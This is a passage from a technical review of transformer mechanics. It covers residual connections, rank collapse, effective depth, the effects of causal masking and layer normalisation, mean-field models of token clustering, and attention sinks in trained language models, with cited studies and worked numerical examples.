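Liu and colleagues found that consecutive updates to a token point in nearly unrelated directions, whereas Gahtan and colleagues found them strongly correlated. These findings may be compatible, because Gahtan and colleagues used a measure that ignores rotation and tests whether two layers distinguish the same inputs. For example, two layers' updates could be at right angles and still carry the same concept information, such as whether a prompt is in French.

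Each state in the residual stream contains all the earlier updates, so similar vectors at neighbouring layers are not evidence that a model wastes its depth. Gahtan and colleagues define "effective depth" as a count of the distinct states the stream passes through. This count would be only 1.96 for a model whose 48 layers added uncorrelated updates of equal size. Fifteen of the 16 language models they tested scored below the corresponding value for their depth, mostly because their updates were correlated.

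The depth at which models change from building features to refining a prediction also depends on how it is measured. Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, repeated several of the Llama tests on Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. On questions about everyday situations, layers switched from opposing the residual stream to reinforcing it 56% to 69% of the way through the model. A layer's five most likely next tokens began to resemble the model's final choices only at 86% to 97%. Neither increasing model size nor training on long chains of reasoning moved these points much relative to total depth.

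### Weakening the residual connection

Hofmann and Mäder multiplied the residual connection in small language models by 0.02. This makes the branch-to-skip ratio 50 times larger for the same block and shrinks any path that bypasses two blocks by a factor of 2,500. Almost all the weight is then on paths that go through every block, which is the opposite extreme from an ensemble.

Two terms added to the training loss to reward differences between tokens did not restore the rank in any of the 18 collapsed networks while the residual connection stayed weak. The gradient of the first term fades as the tokens approach a single direction. The second term, called the hinge, has a gradient that does not fade in this way and was about 9% as large as the gradient of the ordinary training loss. A hinge ten times stronger also failed in the eight networks where it was tried.

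The hinge's gradient was strong in the early blocks but almost absent in the late ones, where the collapse became complete. Tokens therefore became more distinct near the input, but later blocks made them alike again.

The ordinary training gradient on the query and key weights had almost vanished, but setting the residual connection back to full strength raised it at least ten-million-fold before any weight had changed. Partial restoration was less reliable. Raising the residual factor to 0.6 restored the rank in all eight networks of the main study, and 0.3 did so in seven, but 0.1 worked in only two, although the same networks had not collapsed at 0.1 while the factor was being lowered. After 500 more steps of collapse, raising the factor to 0.3 no longer restored the rank in any of the 24-layer networks.

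The 42 networks that regained their rank after Hofmann and Mäder strengthened the connection still predicted text worse than healthy ones. Their loss was 0.21 to 0.56 nats higher at the same training step, which means they gave the correct token 19% to 43% less probability on (geometric) average. Part of this gap may reflect training time lost during the collapse, but a normal rank still doesn't guarantee that a network has learned as much as a healthy one.

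### How early features persist

A residual connection lets a feature survive without any later block recomputing it. For a probe with weights $w$,

$$w^\top h_L = w^\top h_\ell + \sum_{m=\ell+1}^{L} w^\top f_m(h_{m-1}),$$

taking $\beta = 1$ and no normalisation of the stream itself. If an early block marks a prompt as French along $w$, and later blocks write nothing along that direction, the score stays the same up to the last layer. The same holds for a small change to the stream. *Chaos in reason* (2026) points out that the residual connection preserves even a change along the vector's own direction, which normalisation removes from the input to each block.

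The feature may still become harder to read. In Everett's untrained Pre-Norm network, the stream is five times as long after 48 blocks as at the start. If the updates vary randomly between prompts, the spread along any one direction also grows about fivefold, while the difference between French and English prompts stays the same size. A feature that appears halfway through is obscured much less, because the stream grows only 1.4-fold over the remaining 24 blocks. Trained blocks' updates need not be random, and could avoid a useful direction or reinforce it.

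Layers could also erase information from the residual stream. Csordás and colleagues found that in much of the first half of Llama 3.1 70B, layers' outputs tended to point against the existing stream, which the researchers interpret as erasing features, while in the second half the outputs pointed with it. These are averages over the whole vector, so they don't show what happens to any particular concept.

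*Multi-Stream Residual Computation in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) gives more direct evidence that models can keep early information for later use. It describes a 337-million-parameter model with two residual streams instead of one. The middle layers made only 6% of their reads from one stream and 3% of their writes to it, and the late layers then began to use it again. Most of the information from other tokens came in through the other stream. An ordinary transformer has to use one stream for both storing information and bringing it in, so its stored features share space with new ones.

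Models can also learn when residual connections carry little of the input directly to the end. Gahtan and colleagues trained a 12-layer character-level model on Shakespeare's text, with every residual connection multiplied by 0.75. After 24 blocks, the direct path carries only a thousandth of the initial vector, yet the model trained successfully. Any early feature it still used at the end must have passed through some of the blocks. With multipliers of 0.5 or below, the models learned no more than how often each character occurs.

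Even when a feature persists, later layers may no longer use it. Csordás and colleagues replaced one token's vector at a chosen layer with an uninformative average. In arithmetic problems, this changed Llama's answers when the layer was in about the first half of the network, but had little effect in later layers. A probe on those later layers could still find information about the token in its residual stream.

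## Causal masking, layer normalisation and the clustering of tokens

Language models that generate text use a causal mask, which stops each token from attending to later ones, and they normalise vectors at every layer. Most of the theorems discussed so far leave out one or both. The mask changes where tokens converge, and normalisation can determine whether they converge.

### Collapse towards the first token

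Under a causal mask, the first token attends only to itself, so its vector doesn't depend on the rest of the prompt. Every later token gives the first one some weight, and repeated averaging pulls all the later vectors towards the first.

Suppose a prompt has two tokens, the second splits its attention equally between them, and the value matrix is the identity. Then

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ \tfrac12 & \tfrac12 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^L = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1-2^{-L} & 2^{-L} \end{pmatrix}.$$

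After ten layers without residual connections, the second token's own content has a weight of 1/1024, or about 0.001, and the first token supplies the rest. If a residual connection gives the token's previous vector the same weight as the attention output, the second token keeps three quarters of its own content per layer, which leaves 0.056 after ten. The first token takes slightly more layers to dominate in longer prompts. With 128 tokens, each attending evenly to itself and all earlier tokens, the first token supplies about 93% of the last token's vector after ten layers without residual connections.

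The mask also simplifies the eigenvalue rule of Dovonon and colleagues. The eigenvalues of a matrix with zeros above its diagonal are its diagonal entries, so each $\mu$ in that rule is a token's attention weight on itself. Every $\mu$ is real, and only the first token has $\mu = 1$.

Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers*, proved a general version for attention without residual connections. Suppose every weight that the mask allows is at least $\epsilon$, the model's weight matrices stay bounded, and every token can attend to some central token, directly or through others, in at most $r$ steps. Then the between-token part satisfies

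$$\|R_L\| \le C\,(1-\epsilon^r)^{L/r}.$$

For the causal mask, the central token is the first one and $r = 1$. The decay is exponential, whereas the 2021 theorem gives doubly exponential decay. In the two-token example, $\epsilon$ is ½ and the bound halves at each layer, as the difference itself does. For 128 evenly attending tokens, $\epsilon$ is 1/128, so the bound falls by less than 1% per layer, far more slowly than the tokens converge.

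Some models let each token attend only to a window of recent ones, which slows the collapse. If each token divides its attention equally between itself and the token just before it, it takes about 250 layers for the first of 128 tokens to supply half of the last token's vector. Wu and colleagues tested attention-only versions of BERT on 3,000 Wikipedia excerpts. They found exponential decay under all four masks, and slower decay under the more local ones.

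Many models put the same start symbol at the beginning of every prompt. Its vector is identical for all prompts at every layer, because no other token can influence it. Complete collapse onto this vector would erase even properties of the whole prompt, such as its language, which can survive in the common part when attention runs in both directions. At finite depth, a probe can subtract the fixed vector and read what is left. But many models run in the bfloat16 number format, whose relative rounding error can reach 0.004. A share of 0.001 is smaller than this, so rounding would destroy most of the signal wherever the start symbol's vector is large. A share of 0.056 is well above the error. Attention weights can exaggerate the pull toward the start symbol, since trained heads often give the first token most of their attention while taking almost nothing from it.

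### Which axis layer normalisation rescales

Dong and colleagues argue that layer normalisation plays no role in rank collapse. In their notation, as here, each row of $X$ is a token and each column is a coordinate. Layer normalisation rescales each row separately, which multiplies $X$ from the left by a diagonal matrix. Their formula instead uses the mean and standard deviation of each column, taken across tokens, and multiplies from the right. They merge this scaling with the value weights and conclude that it can't raise the rank. Wu and colleagues point out that layer normalisation actually acts on rows, so it can't be merged with the weights.

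The argument has a problem even for columns. Subtracting each column's mean removes the part the tokens share, and dividing by the standard deviation restores their remaining differences to a fixed size, however small they have become. This could not raise the rank, but it would keep the tokens from becoming identical.

With normalisation along the correct axis, whether tokens converge depends on the value matrices. Wu and colleagues prove that tokens still converge exponentially to one point if these matrices only rotate or reflect vectors and every pair of tokens starts with a non-negative cosine. They also give an example in which tokens stay apart. It uses the two-token attention matrix above, no residual connections, and a value matrix that turns $(a, b)$ into $(a, wa + b)$, after which the layer scales each token to length one.

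Take $w = 2$. If the first token starts with a positive first coordinate, it settles at $(0, 1)$. The second token can then stay at $(-0.5, -0.87)$. Averaging with the first token halves its first coordinate to −0.25, and the value matrix turns the result into $(-0.25, -0.43)$. This vector has length one half, so normalisation doubles it and returns the token to where it was. Without normalisation, the same weights would shrink the difference between the tokens to zero.

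Once the first token has settled, about 42% of starting directions lead the second token to this resting point, and the others lead it to the first token. The two tokens can therefore keep full rank forever while almost all information about the second one disappears. A probe at great depth could detect only which of the two points the second token reached.

Wu and colleagues generalise the example and prove that, for suitable weights under a causal mask, tokens have equilibria of every possible rank. The proof does not show that training finds such weights, and relatively few starting positions led to these equilibria in simulations. When the researchers added only normalisation to untrained attention-only networks, the differences between tokens stayed well above zero. Trained networks also needed the other components to maintain these differences. The token matrices of BERT, GPT-2, T5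 and ALBERT kept full rank through all layers, while the average absolute cosine similarity between tokens rose.

Cirrincione also normalises the correct axis, and he calls the operation rank-neutral on the basis of his theorem on exact rank, but the theorem needs one more condition. The tokens $(-1,1)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$ lie on a straight line, so their differences have rank one. Scaling each token to length one puts them on an arc, and their differences then have rank two. The same happens with full layer normalisation in three coordinates, where all of the theorem's stated conditions hold. The theorem is still nearly right, because the rank can never change by more than one.

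It concerns exact rank after a single normalisation, so it doesn't conflict with the example of Wu and colleagues. In their example, two tokens that start in different directions have exact rank two at every finite depth, with or without normalisation. Normalisation changes what the tokens approach as depth increases.

### Tokens as particles on a sphere

A group of mathematicians treats tokens as particles that move on the surface of a sphere, with time in place of depth. Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023), in *A mathematical perspective on Transformers*, give the basic equation:

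$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = P_{x_i} \sum_j a_{ij}\, x_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{\beta x_i^\top x_j}}{\sum_k e^{\beta x_i^\top x_k}} .$$

The operator $P_{x_i}$ removes the part of the average that points along $x_i$, so the token keeps length one, much as it would under normalisation. The number $\beta$ sets how sharply each token's attention concentrates on similar tokens. The model has one head, no mask and no feedforward block, and its query, key and value matrices are all the identity.

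When the value matrix is the identity, every token moves towards the tokens it attends to. This attraction is built into the model, whereas trained value matrices also have negative eigenvalues.

*The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers* (Rigollet, 2026) reviews results showing that, in three or more dimensions, almost every starting arrangement ends with all tokens at one point. It also describes how, when $\beta$ is large, the tokens first gather into several clusters that barely attend to one another. If two equal clusters are at right angles, each gives the other 1.8% of its attention when $\beta = 4$, and less than 0.005% when $\beta = 10$. The clusters drift very slowly until the closest pair merges, and then the next pair.

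Geshkovski, Koubbi and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic metastability in the self-attention model*, proved that such clusters can last for a time that grows exponentially with $\beta$. If $n$ tokens start in well-separated groups of width $\varepsilon$, and $\alpha$ is the largest cosine between tokens of different groups, the groups stay apart for at least

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{n}\, e^{(1-\alpha)\beta}.$$

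In a simulation with five tokens on a circle and $\beta = 4$, two clusters had formed by time 9 and lasted until about time 356. The theorem's conditions are too strict to cover this simulation. For 128 tokens in clusters at right angles, they require a $\beta$ of about 20.

### Whether real models are deep enough for clusters to merge

To compare these times with real models, we have to convert layers to time. One unit of time is roughly the depth over which a token's updates add up to the length of its vector. Given the average updates that Gahtan and colleagues measured, a 12-layer model covers about 6.5 units and a 64-layer model about 11.5. This estimate is crude because the updates include those from the feedforward blocks and may not point towards other tokens.

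Rigollet gives an exact equation for tokens that all have the same cosine $\rho$ with one another:

$$\frac{d\rho}{dt} = \frac{2e^{\beta\rho}(1-\rho)\big((n-1)\rho+1\big)}{e^{\beta}+(n-1)e^{\beta\rho}} .$$

Solving it for 128 tokens that start at right angles shows that they reach a cosine of 0.9 after 3.5 units of time with uniform attention ($\beta = 0$), 4.2 with $\beta = 4$, and about 200 with $\beta = 10$. Real transformers are therefore deep enough for near-total collapse if attention is diffuse. If attention is sharp, clusters have time to form but not to merge.

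Longer prompts need sharper attention to keep tokens distinct, because many weak attractions add up. For very long prompts, Rigollet reports a threshold at $\beta = \log n/(1-\rho)$, where $n$ is the number of tokens and $\rho$ is the cosine between them. Below the threshold, a single attention block without a residual connection gives all tokens almost the same direction, and above it the block leaves their directions nearly unchanged. At a cosine of 0.5, the threshold is about 14 for 1,000 tokens and 23 for 100,000. Several long-context systems, including Qwen, multiply attention scores by a factor that grows with $\log n$.

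The placement of normalisation also affects how fast tokens cluster. In the equal-cosine model, $1-\rho$ eventually falls as $e^{-2t}$ under Post-Norm but only as $1/t^2$ under Pre-Norm, the usual choice in current language models.

Gao, Yang and Chen (2026), in *Clustered Attractor Manifolds and Dynamical Condensation in Self-Attention*, studied a version with discrete layers, residual connections and as many dimensions as tokens. They estimate that small clusters last for about

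$$\frac{1}{\gamma N}\, e^{\beta\sqrt{N}\,\Delta}$$

layers, where $N$ is the number of tokens, $\gamma = 0.3$ is the weight of attention relative to the residual connection, and $\Delta$ is one minus the largest cosine between clusters. In this version the attention score is $\beta\sqrt{N}$ times the cosine. With 1,024 tokens, $\beta = 1$ and $\Delta = 0.5$, the estimate is about 30,000 layers.

Evidence from trained models is limited. Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues ran one Wikipedia paragraph through a version of ALBERT. This model applies the same layer 24 times, so it resembles the particle model more closely than most transformers do. The number of token pairs with a cosine similarity near 1 was still rising at the last layer, and it rose further when the researchers applied the layer 48 times. The trained model therefore stopped well before its tokens finished converging. *Quantifying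 Concentration Phenomena of Mean-Field Transformers in the Low-Temperature Regime* (2026) also treats the early phase, before clusters merge, as the most relevant to models of practical depth.

### Two clusters under causal attention

The causal mask also changes the particle model. In *Clustering in Causal Attention Masking*, Karagodin, Polyanskiy and Rigollet (2024) proved that when the value matrix is the identity, tokens converge to a single cluster whatever the query and key matrices are. They also conjectured that value matrices with distinct positive eigenvalues produce two clusters at opposite points of the sphere.

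*Two-Clustering Regime of Token Dynamics in Causal Attention* (Nguyen, Do and colleagues, 2026) proves much of this conjecture. The proof assumes a symmetric value matrix whose eigenvectors stay the same at every layer, though its eigenvalues may change. The first token attends only to itself, so it drifts towards the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue or its opposite. Each later token also ends at one of these two points if the largest eigenvalue is positive, but this is generally false if that eigenvalue is zero or negative.

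At infinite depth, the token matrix of such a model has rank one, but a linear probe can still separate the tokens at one point from those at the other, so each token retains one binary property. A probe that averages over the tokens could also recover the share of the prompt's tokens at each point, so the model keeps some information about the whole prompt even if the first token is a fixed start symbol.

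### A trained feedforward block that acts late

All of these models fix the weights in advance. Isobe, Inoue and Imaizumi (2026), in *Training-Induced Escape from Token Clustering in a Mean-Field Formulation of Transformers*, instead train the feedforward part of a particle model while its attention weights stay fixed. The training objective adds a penalty on large feedforward weights to the prediction loss. For sufficiently deep models, and under conditions on the loss and the starting arrangement, they prove that the best solution keeps the tokens' distance from a clustered state, measured by an energy, below

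$$C\big(e^{-at} + e^{-a(T-t)}\big),$$

where $T$ is the total depth. Tokens cluster in the early layers and stay clustered through the middle, and near the end the feedforward part can pull them out again. Acting late is cheaper because attention would undo any separation made earlier.

In simulations with 64 tokens on a circle, all 20 runs at the standard setting had this profile. When Isobe and colleagues increased the depth from 40 to 120, the plateau grew while the zones at either end kept their width. They cite a qualitative parallel in pretrained models, where researchers can remove large blocks of middle layers with little damage. The models' tolerance of this removal would be explained equally well if their layers acted as an ensemble and were nearly independent of one another.

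The late escape does not restore lost information, since the feedforward part can enlarge only differences that still exist. The model's loss also depends only on the overall distribution of the final vectors, so training does not reward keeping individual tokens identifiable.

### Laplacian heads

Zhang and Papyan (2026), in *Laplacian Heads Improve Transformers by Smoothing Token Representations*, tested whether smoothing can help. An ordinary head gives each token a weighted average, $AXW$. A Laplacian head gives it the difference between its own vector and that average:

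$$(I - A)\,X W .$$

The head moves tokens towards their averages in directions where the learned matrix $W$ is negative, and moves them apart in directions where $W$ is positive.

Zhang and Papyan replaced some or all of the ordinary heads in each layer and trained the models with the same recipe.

| Model and measure | No Laplacian heads | All heads Laplacian |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifier, CIFAR-100 accuracy | 75.1% | 77.0% |
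| Image classifier, ImageNet accuracy | 81.5% | 82.3% |
| Language model, 135 million parameters, bits per byte | 0.8775 | 0.8741 |
| Language model, 1.45 billion parameters, bits per byte | 0.6850 | 0.6790 |

Bits per byte measures prediction error, so lower is better. The models' tokens became smoother, even though the new heads could have kept them apart. In the image classifiers, differences between tokens of the same image made up a much smaller share of the total variance, and differences between classes a larger share. In the largest language models, fewer directions accounted for 99% of the variance among a text's tokens, and tokens followed by the same next word became easier to separate from the rest.

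On ImageNet, a model with three Laplacian heads out of 12 reached 82.7% accuracy, slightly more than with all 12, so more smoothing was not always better. Laplacian heads also let a model compare a token directly with its context, which may help for reasons unrelated to smoothing.

$(I-A)X$ is zero for a vector shared by all tokens, such as a steering vector added at every position. Ignoring normalisation, a Laplacian head therefore leaves such a vector unchanged, whereas an ordinary head can amplify or shrink it. In the two-token example from the section on one attention layer, where $A$ has eigenvalues 1 and 0.2, a Laplacian head with $\omega = -0.5$ leaves the common part unchanged and multiplies the difference between the tokens by 0.6 per layer. An ordinary head with the same $\omega$ multiplies the common part by 0.5 and the difference by 0.9.

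### What clusters keep and what they erase

Clustering removes most of what distinguishes a token's vector from others in its cluster, leaving mainly the cluster's position. Suppose *Paris* and *Lyon* fall into one cluster and the other words of the sentence into another. A probe for city names then faces less noise, but a probe for telling *Paris* from *Lyon* will fail once the two vectors have merged.

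The weights and the input together determine which differences between tokens survive. According to *Quantifying Concentration Phenomena*, the early phase, when attention is sharp, projects tokens onto a few directions set by the value, query and key matrices. A concept lasts through this phase if it lies along those directions. *The emergence of clusters in self-attention dynamics* (2023) links its clusters to "leaders", a few tokens that attract the others, so in that setting a token would mainly keep information about which leader attracted it.

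Clusters alone are not evidence that a model has organised its concepts. Gao and colleagues started from random vectors with no structure, and sharp attention still produced many tight clusters. It also split a single cluster into small ones when they added enough random noise. A useful test has to compare clusters with labels, as Zhang and Papyan did with image classes and next words. Their results suggest that models do organise concepts, but only for the labels used in training. The results may not carry over to a probe for another concept, because training may have merged the tokens that the probe needs to distinguish.

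## Attention sinks in trained language models as a limit on mixing

Tokens become alike more slowly when attention heads mix them less, and many heads in trained language models mix very little. These heads give most of their attention to one token, usually the first, but take almost no information from it. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), sinks also occur in BERT and in image transformers, which have no causal mask.

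### How a head leaves the residual stream almost unchanged

Softmax makes each token's attention weights sum to one, so a head can't ignore every token at once. It can, however, put most of the weight on a token whose output $x_1 W$ is close to zero, where $W = W_V W_O$ as before. If the first token is such a sink and receives a share $s$ of token $i$'s attention, the head changes the residual stream to approximately

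$$x_i + (1-s)\, m_i W,$$

where $m_i$ is the weighted average of the remaining tokens, including token $i$ itself. With $s = 0.9$, the head mixes a tenth as strongly as it would without the sink. In the two-token example with a residual connection and $\omega = 0.5$, ten layers cut the relative difference between the tokens to 0.045 of its starting value. A sink that took 90% of the attention would leave it at 0.68.

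*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that works this way. When the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends sharply to it, and the apostrophe has the largest value vector in the prompt. Otherwise the head attends to the start symbol, which has the smallest value vector.

Attention weights alone don't show whether a sink has a small value vector. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) reports two kinds of sink in a large image model. Sinks in the early and middle layers had value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length. Many sinks in deeper layers had value vectors of ordinary length and added nearly the same vector to every token. Adding exactly the same vector to every token, like a steering vector applied at every position, changes what the token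 vectors have in common but not the differences between them.

### The over-mixing argument

Barbero and his co-authors argue that deep models with long contexts need sinks to keep tokens distinct. They measure mixing by how much a small change to token $i$ at the input changes token $j$ after $L$ layers. Their proof supports the bound

$$\left\|\frac{\partial x_j^{(L)}}{\partial x_i^{(0)}}\right\| \le C^L \sum_{i=k_0\le k_1\le\dots\le k_L=j}\; \prod_{\ell=1}^{L}\Big(\sum_h a^{(\ell,h)}_{k_\ell k_{\ell-1}} + \delta_{k_\ell k_{\ell-1}}\Big).$$

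The outer sum covers every path from token $i$ to token $j$, and $h$ runs over the heads. The term $\delta$ is 1 when a path stays at the same token and 0 otherwise, and $C$ depends on the size of the weights. The published theorem divides $\delta$ by the number of heads, which doesn't follow from the proof. Under a causal mask, the first token receives no information from later tokens, so no path from a later token runs through it. Attention to the first token therefore reduces the weight on all the paths that could spread a change in a later token.

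More layers, heads and tokens create more paths, so the paper predicts stronger sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts. But the bound is only an upper limit, so it can rise while the actual sensitivity falls. It also treats the attention weights as fixed, although changing a token changes them.

Barbero and colleagues tested the idea on Gemma 7B by changing "greatest" to "best" in the second sentence of a paragraph about Shakespeare. They compared the token vectors of the two versions at every layer, with and without the start symbol. Without the symbol, attention spread more evenly and changing the word affected the vectors much more.

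Removing the symbol may also have damaged the model in other ways. In small models that the same team trained with a start symbol always in first position, removing it cut the share of sink heads from 91% to almost zero and raised the prediction loss from 2.69 to 7.56. At that loss, the geometric average of the probabilities the models gave to the correct tokens was less than a hundredth of what it had been. If Gemma depends on its start symbol in a similar way, the wider spread may partly result from this damage.

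The experiments on context length avoid this problem. The team trained models of about 120 million parameters on 5 billion tokens each, varying only the length of the training sequences. Models trained on 128-token sequences had almost no sinks, and sinks became much more common with longer sequences. All the models reached similar losses.

To compare model sizes, the researchers counted the heads in Llama 3.1 that gave the first token more than 80% of their attention on average. The last column of the table gives a rough estimate of total mixing, calculated by multiplying the fraction of heads below that threshold by the number of layers.

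| Model | Layers | Heads per layer | Sink heads | Layers × share of other heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 32 | 46% | 17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80 | 64 | 73% | 21 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 126 | 128 | 78% | 27 |

Depth rises about fourfold from the smallest model to the largest, but this estimate rises only 1.6-fold, as the over-mixing account would suggest. However, the larger models also have more heads per layer, and if these heads have narrower functions, they may be inactive more often for reasons unrelated to depth.

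Another result in the paper is evidence against a strict need for first-token sinks. Two of the small models differed only in whether a start symbol preceded each document in training. Both had a loss of 2.67, but one had first-token sinks in 28% of its heads and the other in 83%. These percentages leave out sinks at other positions. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports, for instance, that attention in OLMo-2 often concentrates on punctuation.

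### Information loss in long prompts

Information can also disappear as a prompt gets longer, even if the number of layers is fixed. In *Transformers need glasses!*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) compare a prompt with a copy that has its last token repeated once. They prove that the two last-token vectors at the final layer become arbitrarily close as the prompt grows. The proof assumes that the token vectors stay bounded and that the effect of position on attention fades with distance.

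Both prompts end in the same token, so the residual connection carries the same starting vector in each. Only attention can distinguish them, and one extra token changes an average over many tokens very little. Suppose a ten-token question precedes fifty 1s, and the last token attends evenly to everything. The question receives 16.7% of the attention, and adding another 1 lowers this to 16.4%. This change of 0.0027 is smaller than the bfloat16 rounding error of up to 0.004. If the digits vary, the extra digit moves the average by about 0.016 of the distance between that digit's vector and the average, so the difference remains detectable in longer prompts.

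Measurements on Gemma 7B fit this rough calculation. When the sequence was a repeated digit 1, the difference between the two vectors approached the limit of machine precision at about 50 digits. With random digits, this took a longer sequence. In a copying task, commas after every third digit kept the vectors well apart.

The theorem's proof requires the prompts to have the same last token, although Lee describes the theorem as covering prompts that differ only in that token. If the last tokens differed, a residual connection could preserve the difference. The theorem is consistent with the uniqueness result of Nikolaou and colleagues, which assumes exact arithmetic and allows arbitrarily small differences.

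Rank collapse involves all the tokens of one prompt as the number of layers grows, whereas this loss involves the last tokens of two prompts as their length grows. Under a causal mask, the last token of the shorter prompt has the same vector as the second-to-last token of the longer one. The 2025 paper uses this to prove that if all tokens in the longer prompt become identical, the two last-token vectors do too. The reverse is not true, because the last two tokens can be nearly identical while the rest of the prompt stays varied.

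An attention sink can slow the loss of information with depth without reducing the loss with prompt length. If the sink takes 90% of the attention, it shrinks the signal from an extra token to about a tenth of what it would be without the sink. The sink's share may fall slightly as the prompt grows, which could convey some information about length. The 2024 paper treats low sensitivity to earlier tokens as a failure, while the 2025 paper treats high sensitivity as a danger.

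### What denser attention would do

Would heads make tokens more alike if they mixed more? Súkeník, Lampert and colleagues (2026), in *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention*, keep a head's value and output matrices fixed and vary only its attention:

$$Y(\lambda) = \beta Z + \big[(1-\lambda)I + \lambda U\big] Z W .$$

Here $Z$ contains the normalised token vectors, and $\beta$ is the length of the residual stream relative to them. The matrix $U$ spreads each token's attention evenly over itself and all earlier tokens. At $\lambda = 0$ each token attends only to itself, and at $\lambda = 1$ attention is uniform. The researchers had tokens attend to themselves in the case without mixing because a zero-value sink would only have scaled down the output of uniform attention.

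Let $\delta$ be the difference between two normalised tokens, and average over pairs of tokens to get

$$p = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta^\top W \delta\big], \qquad q = \mathbb{E}\,\|W^\top\delta\|^2 .$$

The number $p$ is positive if the value-output matrix $W$ tends to preserve the direction of differences between tokens, and negative if $W$ tends to reverse that direction. Súkeník and his co-authors prove that, to a good approximation, the mean cosine similarity rises steadily with $\lambda$ if $\beta p > 0$ and falls steadily if $\beta p + q < 0$. In between, the similarity can rise or fall. The theorem assumes that all tokens vary in the same way around a shared mean and have positive inner products on average.

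If $W$ is $\omega$ times the identity and $\beta = 1$, the conditions become $\omega > 0$ and $-1 < \omega < 0$, which match the two cases in the corollary of Dovonon and colleagues. With $\omega = 0.5$, both the common part and the differences grow by a factor of 1.5 when each token attends only to itself. Uniform attention without a mask multiplies only the common part by 1.5, so the tokens become more alike. With $\omega = -0.5$, both parts halve when each token attends only to itself, while uniform attention halves only the common part and makes the tokens less alike.

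The team tested Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B, GPT2-XL and Mistral 7B on web text, Wikipedia and code. About half the heads met the condition under which denser attention increases smoothing. Few met the opposite condition, and these were a minority even in GPT2-XL, where they were most common. In Llama 3 8B, the value-output matrices lowered the cosine similarity on average, and the heads' actual attention raised it to slightly above its starting level. Uniform attention raised it much further, though the gap between actual and uniform attention was smaller in GPT2-XL.

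This count leaves out sink heads because their attention doesn't resemble any blend of self-attention and uniform attention. The paper's other figures imply that, with a sink threshold of 40% of attention, more than nine in ten heads in Llama 3.1 8B are sinks. If the threshold was similar here, "half the heads" in the Llama test may mean half of the few heads that aren't sinks.

The test also changes only one head for one step, using weights that the model learned alongside its existing attention patterns. It shows that denser attention would usually increase smoothing in these models, but a network trained with dense attention might learn different value matrices. For any one prompt with linearly independent token vectors, Súkeník and colleagues construct a matrix that cancels the smoothing effect of uniform attention, but a real network would need one matrix that worked for all its prompts.

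### Why sinks cost less than self-attention

Heads can also avoid mixing if each token attends to itself. In 6% of GPT-2 Medium's heads, at least 40% of the attention went from tokens to themselves. The share of such heads was 0.6% in Llama 3.1 8B and 9.5% in Gemma 7B. Súkeník and colleagues attribute the greater frequency of sinks to the smaller weights they need, since weight decay penalises large weights during training.

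To form a sink, every token needs a high score for the same token, which a query-key matrix of rank one can provide. For self-attention, the matrix has to distinguish each token from all the others. Take $n$ token vectors of length one at right angles, and let $\kappa$ be the margin by which the chosen token's score must exceed the rest. Weight decay on the query and key matrices penalises the sum of the singular values of their product, which is

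$$\kappa\sqrt{n}\ \text{ for a sink}, \qquad \kappa n\ \text{ for self-attention}.$$

With 128 tokens, self-attention costs about 11 times as much.

Self-attention also has an advantage, because it adds $x_iW$ to each token, which is part of what a feedforward block can do. When this update is useful, a model with a sink has to produce it elsewhere, at extra cost. Súkeník and colleagues therefore compared whole blocks on a task in which some tokens copy the previous token and others receive an update based only on themselves. With suitable position vectors, the cost of the sink version grows at most logarithmically with prompt length, while the cost of the self-attention version grows linearly. In single blocks trained on more than 100 tokens, the cost grew roughly as $n^{0.09}$ for the sink version and $n^{0.94}$ for the self-attention version.

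These results show that sinks are more efficient only under certain conditions. The proofs also assume that position vectors are added to the tokens, whereas many current models rotate queries and keys according to position. The paper sketches an extension to such models but does not fully prove it.

### Rival explanations

Sinks can arise without any danger of over-mixing. In *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, Ran-Milo (2026) studies a task in which the model must output the average of the preceding tokens at a trigger token and zero everywhere else. Any one-layer softmax model that solves this task almost perfectly must put nearly all its attention on the first token at every non-trigger position. A model that replaces softmax with ReLU can solve the task without a sink, because its attention weights needn't sum to one. On this account, sinks exist because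 heads sometimes need to add nothing, whether or not the network is deep.

Some models have a gate that can reduce a head's output to zero. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) notes that this removes the reason for a sink. But a closed gate also stops mixing, so the absence of sinks in gated models fits the over-mixing account equally well. In the image models of Fesser and colleagues, gating eliminated sinks with small value vectors but increased those that gave all tokens the same update.

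Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, propose that sinks help certain heads focus on nearby tokens. They find that sinks depend mainly on the width of the heads and the lengths of the training texts, and that suppressing sinks doesn't necessarily worsen language modelling. At least for the models they tested, this contradicts the 2025 paper's claim that sinks are necessary for effective learning from long contexts. The effect of context length fits both explanations, because longer texts create more opportunities for mixing but also contain more tokens that a head has to ignore.

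Other work addresses how sinks form or where they appear. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces the massive activations that accompany sinks to one layer. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) proposes that tokens become sinks when their values don't mix with those of other tokens, which is always true of the first token under a causal mask. In its experiment on Llama 3.2 3B, the start symbol still became a sink when moved to position 16. These accounts are compatible with several views of what sinks do.

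It isn't yet clear whether models learn sinks because they prevent over-mixing, or whether reduced mixing is a side effect of heads having no useful information to add. Both explanations predict small value vectors at the sink, and both are consistent with larger models having more sinks. An experiment that varied only depth, with width, number of heads and context length fixed, would help distinguish between them.

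### Where a concept can be read

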